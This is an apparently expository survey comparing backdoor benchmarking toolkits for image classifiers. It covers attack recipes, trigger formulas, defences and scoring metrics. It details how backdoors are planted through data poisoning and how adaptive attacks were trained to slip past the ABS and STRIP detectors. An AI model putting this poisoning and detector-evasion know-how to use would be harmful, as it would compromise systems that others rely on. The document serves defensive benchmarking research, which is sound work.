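The published list omits the initial learning rate, so anyone rebuilding the run has to look for it in the code. Data augmentation also needs checking, because random crops and flips can weaken a corner trigger. In 2022, Wu and colleagues described their training as basic and free of tricks such as augmentation, but the clean network's accuracy of 93.90% would be unusually high for PreAct-ResNet18 without crops and flips.

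When training ends, the folder `./record/badnet_0_1` contains a file called `attack_result.pt`, which holds the victim model and the poisoned data. Every defence starts from this file.

### When the attacker runs the training

Input-Aware and WaNet use the other half of the attack module, which takes clean images and an architecture, learns the trigger and the network's weights, and returns a backdoored model and the learned trigger. Because training is part of these attacks, the toolkit cannot impose the common recipe in full. Input-Aware, for instance, trains a network that sets where the trigger goes for 25 epochs before it trains the rest, and it lowers the learning rate in steps instead of along a cosine curve.

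A BadNets victim and an Input-Aware victim from the same toolkit therefore differ in both their training and their triggers. If a defence does worse against Input-Aware, either difference could be responsible.

The common file format also lets users run attack-defence pairs that would not occur in practice. For example, ABL is meant for cases where the defender trains the model, but in Input-Aware the attacker trains it. Wu and colleagues report a result for this pair, presumably obtained by training with ABL on triggered images saved from the attack. The result can indicate whether ABL copes with varied triggers.

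### Repairing the victim

The defence module also has two halves, one for defenders who receive a dataset and one for defenders who receive a finished model, usually with a few clean images. Defences in the first half can try to pick out the poisoned images, locate the trigger within an image, or train a model without letting the backdoor form. Defences in the second half can test whether the model has a backdoor, find the neurons responsible, or remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning belongs to the second half and is used only to remove the backdoor.

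The README demonstrates this step with ABL. For fine-tuning, the same pattern with `ft` in place of `abl` gives:

```
python ./defense/ft.py --result_file badnet_0_1 \
  --yaml_path ./config/defense/ft/cifar10.yaml \
  --dataset cifar10
```

The `--result_file` argument links the defence to the attack by giving the name of the folder that the attack created. A user can run the same defence on another victim by changing only `--result_file`, or another defence on the same victim by changing only the script and its configuration file.

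Fine-tuning starts with the victim model and 2,500 clean images. Wei and colleagues found that BackdoorBench draws these images from the victim's own training data. The model trains for 100 epochs in batches of 256, again with a cosine schedule and seed 0. This amounts to about 1,000 updates and 250,000 images processed, compared with five million images when the model was first trained, so the repair takes about one-twentieth as much computing as the attack. The output is a repaired network with the same architecture. The user can change the number of clean images, the number of epochs and the other training settings.

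`attack_result.pt` contains more data than a real defender would have. The function that loads it, `load_attack_result`, returns the victim model, the poisoned training data and the triggered test images. The toolkit needs the triggered images to compute attack success, but using them to choose a defence's settings would be cheating. The file format does not prevent this, so anyone writing a new defence has to keep to the threat model themselves.

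### Scoring and examining the result

The evaluation module runs both networks on ordinary and triggered test images. It reports clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that still receive their true class. Wu and colleagues give these results for the run:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 91.32% | 95.03% | 4.67% |
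| After fine-tuning | 89.96% | 1.48% | 89.39% |

The victim network classifies about 8,553 of the 9,000 non-airplane test images as airplanes when they carry the white square. After fine-tuning, that number falls to about 133. The repaired network classifies about 8,045 of the images correctly and puts the remaining 822 in other wrong classes. Its robust accuracy is almost as high as its clean accuracy, so the white square hardly affects it any more.

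The published results also show that BackdoorBench leaves images from the target class, "airplane", out of its triggered test set. Some defences damaged the network so badly that it assigned every image to the same class, which gives a clean accuracy of 10.00% on ten equally common classes. When that class was not "airplane", the robust accuracy was 11.11%, or one-ninth, which is possible only if the triggered test set excludes airplanes.

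The 2024 version adds two composite scores, the defence effectiveness rating (DER) and the robust improvement rate. Both rise when the repair succeeds and fall when the model loses clean accuracy. On these figures, the run scores 0.96 and 0.92 out of 1.

The analysis module takes the same saved models and produces pictures and diagnostic measurements. t-SNE plots the network's internal features for many images as points on a plane, where a tight cluster of triggered images suggests that a backdoor has formed. Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A confusion matrix shows which classes the network mistakes for which, and could show how it classified those 822 images.

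BackdoorBench also introduces the frequency saliency map, which shows how much each frequency in an image contributes to the model's answer. Low frequencies are smooth, gradual variations, and high frequencies are sharp edges and fine detail. When Wu and colleagues applied the map to BadNets at 10% poisoning, some high frequencies contributed enormously to the backdoored model's answer on a triggered image. After fine-tuning, low frequencies mattered again. This fits the idea that the backdoored model had learned to respond to the sharp edges of the square, although the comparison shows only one image.

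### The leaderboard and the downloadable victims

BackdoorBench's website has a leaderboard of results for every attack-defence pair the team has evaluated. A researcher with a new defence can look up how well fine-tuning, NAD or ANP worked against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate without rerunning them. But comparing the new defence with those figures is fair only if it is tested on the same victim model, because a victim trained on another machine may have a stronger or weaker backdoor.

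The model zoo, which Wu and colleagues added in the 2024 extension, addresses this problem. The user chooses a dataset, network, attack, defence and poisoning rate, and downloads the model with its poisoned training and test data. For attacks such as WaNet and Input-Aware, the download also includes the extra images that these attacks use in training. Researchers can then test a new defence on the same networks that produced the leaderboard's figures, so differences between attacked networks don't affect the comparison. They also don't have to train dozens of networks before the first test.

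Other papers appear to share results in this way. The figures for fine-tuning against BadNets in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* match BackdoorBench's to the second decimal place, both before and after the repair. Independent experiments would hardly agree so closely, so the later paper must have reused the result or the victim model, or repeated the run with identical settings. That makes its comparison with fine-tuning fairer, but its 1.48% does not confirm the same figure in BackdoorBench.

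Sharing also makes everyone depend on the same few victim networks. If one happens to be easy to repair, every defence tested on it will look better than it is. Developers can also adjust a new method until it does well on victims they have already seen.

The arrangement also depends on the files staying online. BackdoorBench's developers promise high reproducibility on its homepage because the methods, settings, trained models and scripts are all public. But at some point the shared location of the backdoored models stopped working, and the developers had to repost them under a new link.

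### What the toolkit standardises

The table sets out which parts of an experiment are the same for every method.

| Part of the experiment | Standardised? |
|---|---|
| Data loading and processing | Yes |
| Choice of images to poison | Yes for data-poisoning attacks: the toolkit chooses them from the rate |
| Network architectures | Yes |
| Training recipe for the victim | Yes for data-poisoning attacks, no for training-controlled ones |
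| Poisoning rates | Yes: 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Scores | Yes |
| Each defence's own settings | No: they come from the original paper or from a search |

The last row matters most for the ranking of defences. Wu and colleagues did not tune each method separately for each experiment. They used the original paper's recommended value if it gave one, as with ANP's two main settings. Otherwise, they searched for a value that roughly reproduced the paper's published result in the same situation, then kept it for every other dataset, network and poisoning rate.

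They give two reasons for not doing a full search for the best settings. The search would need an enormous amount of computing, because most methods have several settings and the best values may change with the dataset, the network and the opposing method. They also argue that a full search would be unfair even if they had enough computing power. A defender in practice has no rule for finding the best values, so a method that works only with perfect settings deserves a lower score.

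The second argument is a good one, but the procedure favours some methods over others. A defence developed on CIFAR-10 with a residual network comes with settings that suit that dataset and architecture, while one developed on larger photographs does not. Because each setting stays the same everywhere, a poor result on Tiny ImageNet could mean that the method fails there or only that its CIFAR-10 settings do. To find out which, a researcher can change the values in the configuration file and rerun the defence on the same victim, but the new result is not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

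### Which methods are included

Wu and colleagues include a method only if it is representative and easy to implement and reproduce. A representative method is either a classic, such as BadNets, or a recent method from a leading conference or journal. They leave out methods with many steps that depend on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because these methods have too many settings or give different results each time.

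The second criterion keeps unreliable code out of the toolkit, but it also makes the leaderboard an unfair sample of the literature. Complicated methods are missing whether or not they work, and an attacker has no reason to avoid an attack just because it is hard to program. The team did not apply the criterion strictly, and included Neural Cleanse even though its results vary widely from one seed to the next.

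The toolkit has grown quickly, and its published counts of attacks and defences depend on the date and the document. Wu and colleagues began with 8 attacks and 9 defences in 2022. Their longer version had 16 attacks and 27 defences in January 2024, and a July revision had 20 and 32. The journal version kept those numbers in August 2025.

| Date | Document | Attacks | Defences | Evaluated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
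| 2022 | Conference paper | 8 | 9 | 8,000 |
| January 2024 | Longer preprint | 16 | 27 | 11,492 |
| July 2024 | Revised preprint | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| August 2025 | Journal article | 20 | 32 | 11,492 |
| November 2025 | README | 16 | 28 | not given |

The README is the newest document but lists fewer methods than the journal article. It omits four of the article's attacks, including Adap-Blend, and three of its defences. It also counts the detection method STRIP once, while the article counts two versions. Someone who needs one of the missing methods should check that the code is there before planning an experiment around it.

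The number of evaluated pairs did not change after January 2024, although the toolkit gained four attacks and five defences. The large experiment covers only 12 attacks and 16 defences, so it leaves out many of the implemented methods. With five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets, a full grid would have 15,360 pairs. Some of those are impossible, such as a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of a dataset with 100 classes. The 8,000 pairs from 2022 include 800 runs with no defence, so at most 7,200 test a defence.

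The experiments also changed between versions. The 2022 paper used five convolutional networks. The 2024 version kept PreAct-ResNet18, switched to a variant of VGG-19 with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal signals), and replaced the other three with ConvNeXt-tiny and a vision transformer. The clean accuracy of PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 changed only slightly, from 93.90% to 93.65%, but a paper that cites "BackdoorBench results" should give the version because the name covers two sets of experiments.

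## Which design choices separate the main image toolkits?

BackdoorBench's route from clean images to a leaderboard is only one way to build a toolkit. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, describe what they believe was the first open-source platform made specifically for testing backdoors, and they settled many of the same questions differently. So did Li and colleagues in BackdoorBox. Even BadNets, the simplest attack, becomes three different experiments if a user follows each toolkit's CIFAR-10 example and leaves the other settings alone:

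| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3 × 3 square of random pixel values | 3 × 3 white square | 3 × 3 white square |
| Starting point | A clean, trained network | An untrained network | An untrained network |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Length of training | 50 epochs | 100 epochs | 200 epochs |

Users can change these values with an option or a line of code, but the design decisions behind them are harder to change because they determine which attackers and defenders a toolkit can represent.

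### Open platform or contest

TrojAI is a contest for methods that detect backdoored models. According to Pang and colleagues, it supplies more than 10,000 backdoored image and text models, and the main score is detection accuracy. The attacks are fixed, and entrants do not know which attack produced which model.

Secrecy makes the test fairer because developers cannot easily tune a method to the attacks, whereas they can with BackdoorBench's downloadable victim models. Using more models also helps. Pang and colleagues trained ten models for each attack in each setting, so each detection changes the detection rate by ten percentage points.

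But developers can't learn from this kind of contest why their detector failed. If it misses 300 models, for example, they can't tell whether those models share an attack. The format also excludes methods that repair models or filter inputs, and it rules out adaptive attacks because outsiders can't retrain the models to evade a particular detector.

TrojanZoo is open, so its users can adapt attacks to particular defences. Pang and colleagues started from IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the network's weights together, and adapted it to counter four defences. One was ABS, which inspects models for neurons that push inputs towards a single class. They added ABS's search objective to the attack's training loss, so that the network learned to pass ABS's inspection.

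Another defence was STRIP, which blends each incoming image with clean images and flags it if the network keeps giving the same confident answer. Because blending makes the trigger fainter, the adapted attack also trained the network on images with a faint trigger and their true labels, so that it would respond only to the full-strength trigger. With a 6 × 6 trigger, the share of triggered images that STRIP caught fell by more than 85 percentage points.

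### The attacker each toolkit has in mind

In TrojanZoo's threat model, the attacker publishes a pre-trained network. The victim reuses its feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into a list of features, then attaches a classifier and may fine-tune the result. Because the victim never receives the attacker's training data, Pang and colleagues left out defences that remove poisoned examples from a dataset.

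TrojanZoo can test whether a backdoor survives the victim's own training. Unlike BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox, it includes the Latent Backdoor attack, which ties the trigger to the target class's internal features instead of its final label, so replacing the classifier does little to weaken the backdoor. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks, the success rate of BadNets fell from 72.4% to 30.4%, while that of Latent Backdoor fell only from 100% to 95.3%.

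BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox also cover a victim who collects a poisoned dataset and trains a model on it, so they can include defences such as ABL, which need the poisoned data. This difference also means that the same defence may be used for different tasks in different toolkits. Activation clustering, for example, groups images by the network's internal responses to them. Wu and colleagues describe the images labelled with the target class as forming two clusters, the smaller of which contains the poisoned images. TrojanZoo has no poisoned dataset to clean, so Pang and colleagues used activation clustering to screen incoming images after deployment. A poor result there is therefore not evidence that the method fails at cleaning training data.

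The assumed attacker also affects BadNets results. TrojanZoo's version apparently adds triggered images to every training batch alongside their clean originals. An attacker who can only add files to someone else's dataset cannot control what goes into each batch. In a comparison by Pang and colleagues, BadNets succeeded 72.4% of the time with this method and 59.3% when they mixed the triggered images into the dataset beforehand. Using the first figure as the strength of a data-poisoning attack would therefore overstate it by about 13 points.

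TrojanZoo also includes an attack that fits neither of BackdoorBench's two threat models. The Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor (ESB) leaves the original network intact and adds a small module that overrides the network's output when the trigger is detected. Li and colleagues described this third kind of attacker but did not implement it.

### One formula for many triggers

Papers on different attacks often use triggers of different shapes, sizes and strengths, so a higher success rate may come from a bolder trigger and not from a better attack. TrojanZoo separates the two by giving its attacks a common definition of a trigger $r$, which has three parts: a mask $m$, a transparency $\alpha$ and a pattern $p$. Pang and colleagues write the triggered image as

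$$x \oplus r = (1-m)\odot\big[(1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,p(x)\big] + m\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the image keeps its original pixel. Where the mask is 0, the pixel becomes a mixture of the original and the pattern.

The equation does not match the paper's experiments. In the equation, a larger $\alpha$ makes the trigger stronger, but in the experiments $\alpha = 0$ means a fully opaque trigger and 0.8 a faint one, as the word "transparency" suggests. To reproduce the experiments, a reader has to swap the two weights, $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For example, at a transparency of 0.8, a white trigger changes the brightness of a grey pixel from 100 (on a scale from 0 to 255) to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

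TrojanZoo's software reverses the scale again. Its documentation defines the option `mark_alpha` as opacity, with a default of 1.0, so a transparency of 0.8 in the paper corresponds to `mark_alpha=0.2`. Copying 0.8 from the paper raises the pixel's brightness by 124, to 224, instead of by 31, making the trigger four times as strong as intended.

With a shared definition, the attacks become variations on one optimisation problem. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $y_t$ the target label, $\ell$ the training error and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of triggers the attacker may use. The attacker solves

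$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R},\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus r),\, y_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards sending triggered images to the target class, the second rewards classifying clean images correctly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. BadNets fixes the trigger and adjusts only the weights. TrojanNN fixes the trigger's shape and position, chooses a pattern that excites neurons clean images rarely use, and then adjusts the weights. IMC adjusts the trigger and the weights together. A user can give all three the same 3 × 3 mask and transparency, so any remaining difference in success comes from the optimisation.

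Using the same trigger for every attack can be unfair to an attack that depends on a particular kind. ESB, which has to recognise its trigger exactly, succeeded 10.3% of the time with a faint 3 × 3 trigger on CIFAR-10, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. With an opaque trigger on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it succeeded every time.

Because the pattern $p(x)$ may depend on the image, the formula also covers WaNet if the mask is 0 everywhere and the pattern is the warped image itself. The mask and transparency then describe nothing useful about the attack. For such cases, TrojanZoo accepts a custom function, `add_mark_fn`, in place of the standard mixing.

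BackdoorBox uses a simpler version of the same idea. In the README by Li and colleagues, each trigger consists of a `pattern` and a `weight`, both the size of the image. The weight is 0 where the image is unchanged, 1 where the pattern replaces it, and between 0 and 1 where the trigger is translucent, so a single array sets both the mask and the transparency.

Toolkits can implement the same attack differently even when they share a formula. BackdoorBench's Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image. TrojanZoo's Targeted Backdoor comes from the same paper by Chen and colleagues, but it places a patch at random positions. BackdoorBox's example of Blended on 224 × 224-pixel photographs mixes a 3 × 3 white square into one corner at 20% opacity, which alters nine of the 50,176 pixels.

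### Before or after the random crop

Training images usually pass through a sequence of transformations, such as a random crop, a random flip and a conversion to numbers. BackdoorBox adds the trigger as another transformation in this sequence. The user chooses where to insert it with the setting `poisoned_transform_train_index`, and a second setting controls the position for test images. Li and colleagues list this as one of the toolkit's advantages over TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench, and point out that most implementations can add the trigger only at the end.

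The position matters a great deal for a small trigger. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 pads each 32 × 32 image with four pixels on every side and then cuts a random 32 × 32 window out of the 40 × 40 result. There are 81 possible windows. If the image already has a 3 × 3 white square in its bottom-right corner:

- 25 windows contain the whole square, though only one leaves it exactly in the corner;
- 24 contain part of it;
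- 32 miss it completely.

The random flip then moves half of the remaining squares to the left side. At a 10% poisoning rate, about 2,000 of the 5,000 poisoned images in each epoch would have the label "airplane" but no trigger. From the rest, the network would learn to respond to a white square, or a piece of one, in a range of positions.

If the trigger goes on after the crop and the flip, all 5,000 images have a complete square in the same place. The backdoor is then easier to learn but may respond only to that position. The order of these steps probably helps explain why augmentation made a one-corner trigger essentially useless for Turner and colleagues.

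Whether the trigger should be added before or after cropping depends on the attacker being simulated. Someone who poisons a dataset supplies finished image files that the victim crops later, so they must add the trigger before cropping. Someone who runs the training can add it afterwards. TrojanZoo's trigger function works on batches of images that are already in numerical form, which normally means after cropping. This fits its assumption that the attacker trains the model.

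At test time, the order in which an experimenter adds the trigger and transforms the image can determine whether a defence affects the trigger. ShrinkPad, one of BackdoorBox's defences, shrinks each incoming image and pads it back to its original size, so a corner trigger ends up slightly smaller and in a different place. A real attacker's trigger is already in the image when it reaches the defence. If an experimenter adds the trigger after the shrinking, ShrinkPad will look useless because it never had a chance to alter the trigger.

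BackdoorBox lets users choose when the trigger is added, which gives them one more setting to report. Two papers could use its BadNets attack with the same square trigger and 5% poisoning rate, yet test different attacks because they added the trigger at different stages of preprocessing.

### Classes, functions and adding a new method

TrojanZoo relies heavily on subclasses. A class bundles data with the functions that work on it, and a subclass inherits everything from its parent class except what it replaces. According to TrojanZoo's README, the `trojanzoo` package contains abstract classes and general tools, and the `trojanvision` package contains the classes for image classification.

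To add an attack, a researcher writes a subclass of `Attack`, registers it under a name and, if necessary, adds a configuration file. The same procedure works for defences, datasets and models. The new attack inherits the existing code, so a researcher writing an adaptive version of an attack has to replace only the steps that change. But a reader who wants to know what the attack does may have to follow it through several levels of parent classes.

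In 2022, Wu and colleagues took the opposite approach to TrojanZoo and wrote each BackdoorBench method as a series of functions that run one after another. By 2024, they had reorganised all the methods into classes too, but they kept the structure mostly flat, with little inheritance, which they argue is easier for academic users to understand. Since then, the two toolkits' structures have differed mainly in how much inheritance they use.

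Yu (2024), who was working on a benchmark for several kinds of data, makes a related criticism, arguing that TrojanZoo is too tightly integrated to extend easily beyond images. However, TrojanZoo has a separate general package that looks designed for such an extension, and Pang and colleagues planned versions for other fields. Both criticisms come from developers of competing toolkits, and neither Yu nor Wu and colleagues report testing them, for example by timing how long newcomers take to add the same attack to each toolkit. BackdoorBench has gained more methods, but that may reflect the size of its team as much as the structure of its code.

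BackdoorBox falls between the two. Its data-poisoning attacks share one base class, with common variable names and functions such as `get_poisoned_dataset` and `get_model`, so a researcher who has learned to run BadNets can run Blended with few changes. Some training-controlled attacks don't fit this pattern. In Input-Aware, for example, the triggers keep changing until training ends, so the user has to call `get_poisoned_dataset` after training, whereas with BadNets the user can call it before. A script that loops over all the attacks has to handle these separately.

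The toolkits also differ in how a user sets up a run. BackdoorBench and TrojanZoo take options on the command line, which makes it easy to repeat an experiment at several poisoning rates. BackdoorBox users edit a Python example file, because Li and colleagues considered the settings too complex for command-line options. Editing a file is slower for large sweeps, but the edited file is a good record of the run.

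TrojanZoo reads settings from up to five places: the package's defaults, the user's own defaults, a file in the working folder, a file named in the command, and the command itself. Later sources override earlier ones. This saves typing, but two people who enter the same command can run different experiments if their personal defaults differ. TrojanZoo also discards results unless the user adds `--save`.

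### Using parts separately, with other data and models

Li and colleagues designed BackdoorBox for the common case where a user needs only part of a toolkit. Users can take out the poisoned dataset, the attacked model or the repaired model at each stage, and they can supply their own network. For example, someone with a new detector can use BackdoorBox's poisoned images with their own training code, and a company can run a defence on a model it already has. The toolkit supports MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly, as well as any collection of images sorted into one folder per class.

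Li and colleagues present support for outside data and models as another advantage over TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench. The difference from TrojanZoo is mainly in the effort required. TrojanZoo also accepts new datasets and models, but the user has to write and register a subclass for each. Other software can then use its datasets and networks as ordinary PyTorch objects.

BackdoorBench's defence scripts read an `attack_result.pt` file, so someone with a victim model from elsewhere would first have to convert the model and its data to that format. BackdoorBox has no leaderboard like BackdoorBench's. Its README still listed a benchmark as "coming soon" in November 2025, so researchers testing a new defence with it also have to run every competing defence themselves.

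TrojanZoo needs Python 3.11 or later, whereas the instructions for BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox specify Python 3.8. Using one toolkit for attacks and another for defences will require separate installations and a way to pass the model between them.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Backdoor Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers backdoors as one of several threats. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four: altered inputs that fool a trained model, poisoned training data, theft of a model through repeated queries, and attacks on the privacy of the training data. IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. ART's early releases dealt mostly with altered inputs, until version 0.3.0 added a defence that clusters the network's responses to the training examples, as IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*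 describes.

ART works with several machine-learning libraries, including TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost, according to IBM Research. The three image toolkits are built only on PyTorch. ART therefore suits a company that wants to check one product against several threats, or has a model that is not a neural network. It is less suitable for ranking backdoor defences. In 2022, Pang and colleagues counted only three backdoor attacks and three defences in it.

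ART's breadth takes upkeep, and new releases can drop support that older experiments need. Version 1.20.0 removed TensorFlow 1 and MXNet support, along with the attacks that existed only for those libraries, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. The project is still active. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page dates version 1.20.1 to July 2025, and OpenTrain, an index of research code, shows a change to the repository in December 2025.

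Backdoor Toolbox is closer to BackdoorBench in scope. *Backdoor Pony* (Mercier, Smolin and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 attacks and ten defences, all for images. Most of the defences look for poisoned training examples or triggered inputs, and only a few repair a model. The attacks include TaCT and an adaptive attack from a paper that questions whether poisoned and clean images separate in a network's internal features. Many of the detectors rely on that separation, so the collection is well suited to testing this weakness.

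### Methods, licences and updates

| | TrojanZoo | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 (paper, 2022) | 16 (README, November 2025) | 14 (README, November 2025) |
| Defences | 14 (paper, 2022) | 28 (README, November 2025) | 11 (README, November 2025) |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, ImageNet and VGGFace2 in the main experiments | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10, any local image folder |
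| Licence | GPL 3.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | GPL |
| Last update | 11 August 2024 | By November 2025 | About March 2025, or later |

TrojanZoo's date comes from Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks code repositories. BackdoorBox's date is an estimate based on the site's *Topic* listing. That listing appears to date from about May 2025 and gives the last change as about two months earlier.

The toolkits' licences affect how companies can use them. BackdoorBench's licence prohibits commercial use, so a company would need permission to test its products with the code. The GPL allows commercial use, but anyone who distributes software built on GPL code has to release it under the same terms. ART's MIT licence imposes almost no conditions.

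Published counts for the same toolkit often disagree, as they do for BackdoorBox. Li and colleagues counted 13 attacks and ten defences in their 2023 paper, while Mercier and colleagues, writing at about the same time, counted 12 attacks and seven defences. The lower count leaves out three defences, DBD, Spectral Signatures and CutMix, which Li and colleagues' paper presents as implemented but the toolkit's README still listed as under development in November 2025. It also leaves out one attack, UBW-P, a method for watermarking datasets that the README does not list.

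An earlier README by Li and colleagues also lists 13 attacks, but it includes the newer BATT and leaves out UBW-P. It lists nine defences: the seven that Mercier and colleagues found and two new ones. By November 2025, the developers had added one more attack and two more defences.

Other discrepancies come from what counts as a method. Mercier and colleagues count BadNets twice for Backdoor Toolbox, once with a single target class and once with a different target for each class. BackdoorBox lists fine-tuning and pruning separately, although both come from the paper that introduced fine-pruning. BackdoorBench's README lists 30 names under its heading of 28 defences because two appear twice. In a single document from July 2024, Wu and colleagues gave the number of defences as 32 in most places and 31 in one.

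## What do the standard scores measure, and when do they mislead?

A low attack success rate shows that few triggered images are still assigned to the attacker's class, but they may still be misclassified. Suppose the trigger is a yellow square, and a repaired traffic-sign classifier labels a stop sign with that square as a yield sign instead of the attacker's class. The attack has failed, but the car still doesn't stop. Robust accuracy counts this as an error because it measures the share of triggered images that are assigned their true class.

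A network gives each image one label, and BackdoorBench leaves images of the target class out of its triggered test set. No image can therefore count towards both scores, so

$$\text{ASR} + \text{robust accuracy} \le 1.$$

If the two scores sum to less than 1, the difference is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to neither their true class nor the target class. If an experimenter included images from the target class, say "airplane", an airplane classified as "airplane" would count towards both scores and the sum could exceed 1.

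Wu and colleagues treat a small shortfall as a sign that a defence restores the right labels. With PreAct-ResNet18 at 5% poisoning, they found the smallest shortfalls on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, and they conclude that the right label is harder to recover when there are more classes.

Much of the difference probably has a simpler cause, which is that some datasets are harder to classify even without an attack. The same network, trained without poison, misclassifies about 6% of ordinary images on CIFAR-10, 2% on GTSRB, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 42% on Tiny ImageNet. A repaired network is unlikely to do better than this on triggered images, so it is fairer to compare its robust accuracy with its own clean accuracy than with 100%. Only GTSRB clearly supports the explanation based on the number of classes, because its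 shortfall is larger than CIFAR-10's even though the clean network makes fewer mistakes on it.

### Two composite scores

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines attack success and clean accuracy in one number. It first appeared in the 2023 paper on sharpness-aware fine-tuning, and BackdoorBench adopted it. Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which uses robust accuracy in place of attack success. Writing CA for clean accuracy, RA for robust accuracy and Δ for the value before the defence minus the value after it, the two scores are

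$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{RIR} = \frac{\max(0, -\Delta_{\text{RA}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}.$$

For example, a good repair might cut attack success from 95% to 5% while clean accuracy falls from 91% to 90%. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.945. The table compares this repair with some invented alternatives on a ten-class problem where the target class is airplane:

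| Result of the defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair | 95% → 5% | 91% → 90% | 4% → 88% | 0.945 | 0.915 |
| No change | 95% → 95% | 91% → 91% | 4% → 4% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Network guesses at random | 95% → 10% | 93% → 10% | 4% → 10% | 0.510 | 0.115 |
| Network always answers "frog" | 95% → 0% | 93% → 10% | 4% → 11% | 0.560 | 0.120 |
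| Network always answers "airplane" | 95% → 100% | 93% → 10% | 4% → 0% | 0.085 | 0.085 |

A defence that does nothing gets a DER of 0.5, so a DER of 0.51 is close to worthless. Destroying the network scores slightly higher than leaving it alone, because the fall in attack success slightly outweighs the loss of accuracy. The two networks that each always predict a single class are equally useless, but one scores 0.56 and the other 0.085, depending only on which class they predict. All three ruined networks get a low RIR, so it is worth reporting alongside DER.

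DER also gives equal weight to a point of attack success and a point of clean accuracy. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 35% without reducing clean accuracy scores 0.80, and so does one that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% but loses 30 points of clean accuracy. A hospital and a photo-sorting app would probably choose differently between the two.

The highest possible DER depends on the strength of the attack. In BackdoorBench, the BadNets attack succeeded only 1.23% of the time at 0.1% poisoning, so even a perfect repair could score no more than 0.506. An average DER over several poisoning rates therefore partly reflects how well the attacks worked.

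The max(0, ...) terms keep both scores between 0 and 1, but they ignore gains in clean accuracy and increases in attack success. Suppose two defences cut attack success from 95% to 5% on a model with 90% clean accuracy, and one also raises clean accuracy to 93%. Both score 0.95. A defence that raised attack success from 50% to 90% would score 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

A rise in clean accuracy, which DER hides, may also be a sign that the victim model was not fully trained before the repair. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) reports such rises in 13 of 15 BackdoorBench leaderboard results for incompletely trained victim models, and in none of 25 for healthy ones. Anyone who uses DER should therefore print the signed changes next to it.

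### The scores that TrojanZoo adds

TrojanZoo has six scores for attacks and ten for defences. Some are versions of attack success and clean accuracy, and others measure things those two don't.

One score is the network's average confidence in the target class, taken over the triggered images it still assigns to that class. Pang and colleagues tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 against fine-pruning and adversarial retraining, which trains a network to resist small harmful changes to its inputs. Each defence cut attack success from 93.3% to about 10%, but average confidence in the remaining successful attacks was 0.60 after fine-pruning and 0.84 after adversarial retraining. A system that ignores answers below 80% confidence would therefore probably stop more of the remaining attacks after fine-pruning than after adversarial retraining. When attack success is low, however, this average is calculated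 from few images. TrojanZoo also records confidence in the true class on clean images, which can fall before accuracy does.

The area under the trade-off curve describes an attack across a range of strengths. Pang and colleagues varied the share of triggered images in training and plotted the loss of clean accuracy against attack success. A small area means the attacker can raise attack success a long way before clean accuracy drops much. IMC had the smallest area. But they rescaled each attack's results to run from 0 to 1, so a weak attack and a strong one can have the same area. The score is therefore only useful alongside the original percentages.

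The neuron-separation ratio looks inside the network. Let $N_c$ be the set of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to clean images, and $N_t$ the set, of the same size, that responds most strongly to triggered ones. The ratio is

$$\text{NSR} = 1 - \frac{|N_t \cap N_c|}{|N_t \cup N_c|}.$$

It is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no neuron in common. These are some of Pang and colleagues' results before and after fine-pruning:

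| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| BadNets | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Latent Backdoor | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| IMC | 0.64 | 0.38 |

If each set had 100 neurons, the ratios for BadNets would mean that the sets shared about 58 neurons before fine-pruning and 89 after it, compared with 98 or 99 in the model without a backdoor. Fine-pruning therefore left a visible difference between the sets for clean and triggered images, even for BadNets, where it had removed most of the attack's success. The differences were larger for Latent Backdoor and IMC, which still succeeded more than 70% of the time after fine-pruning.

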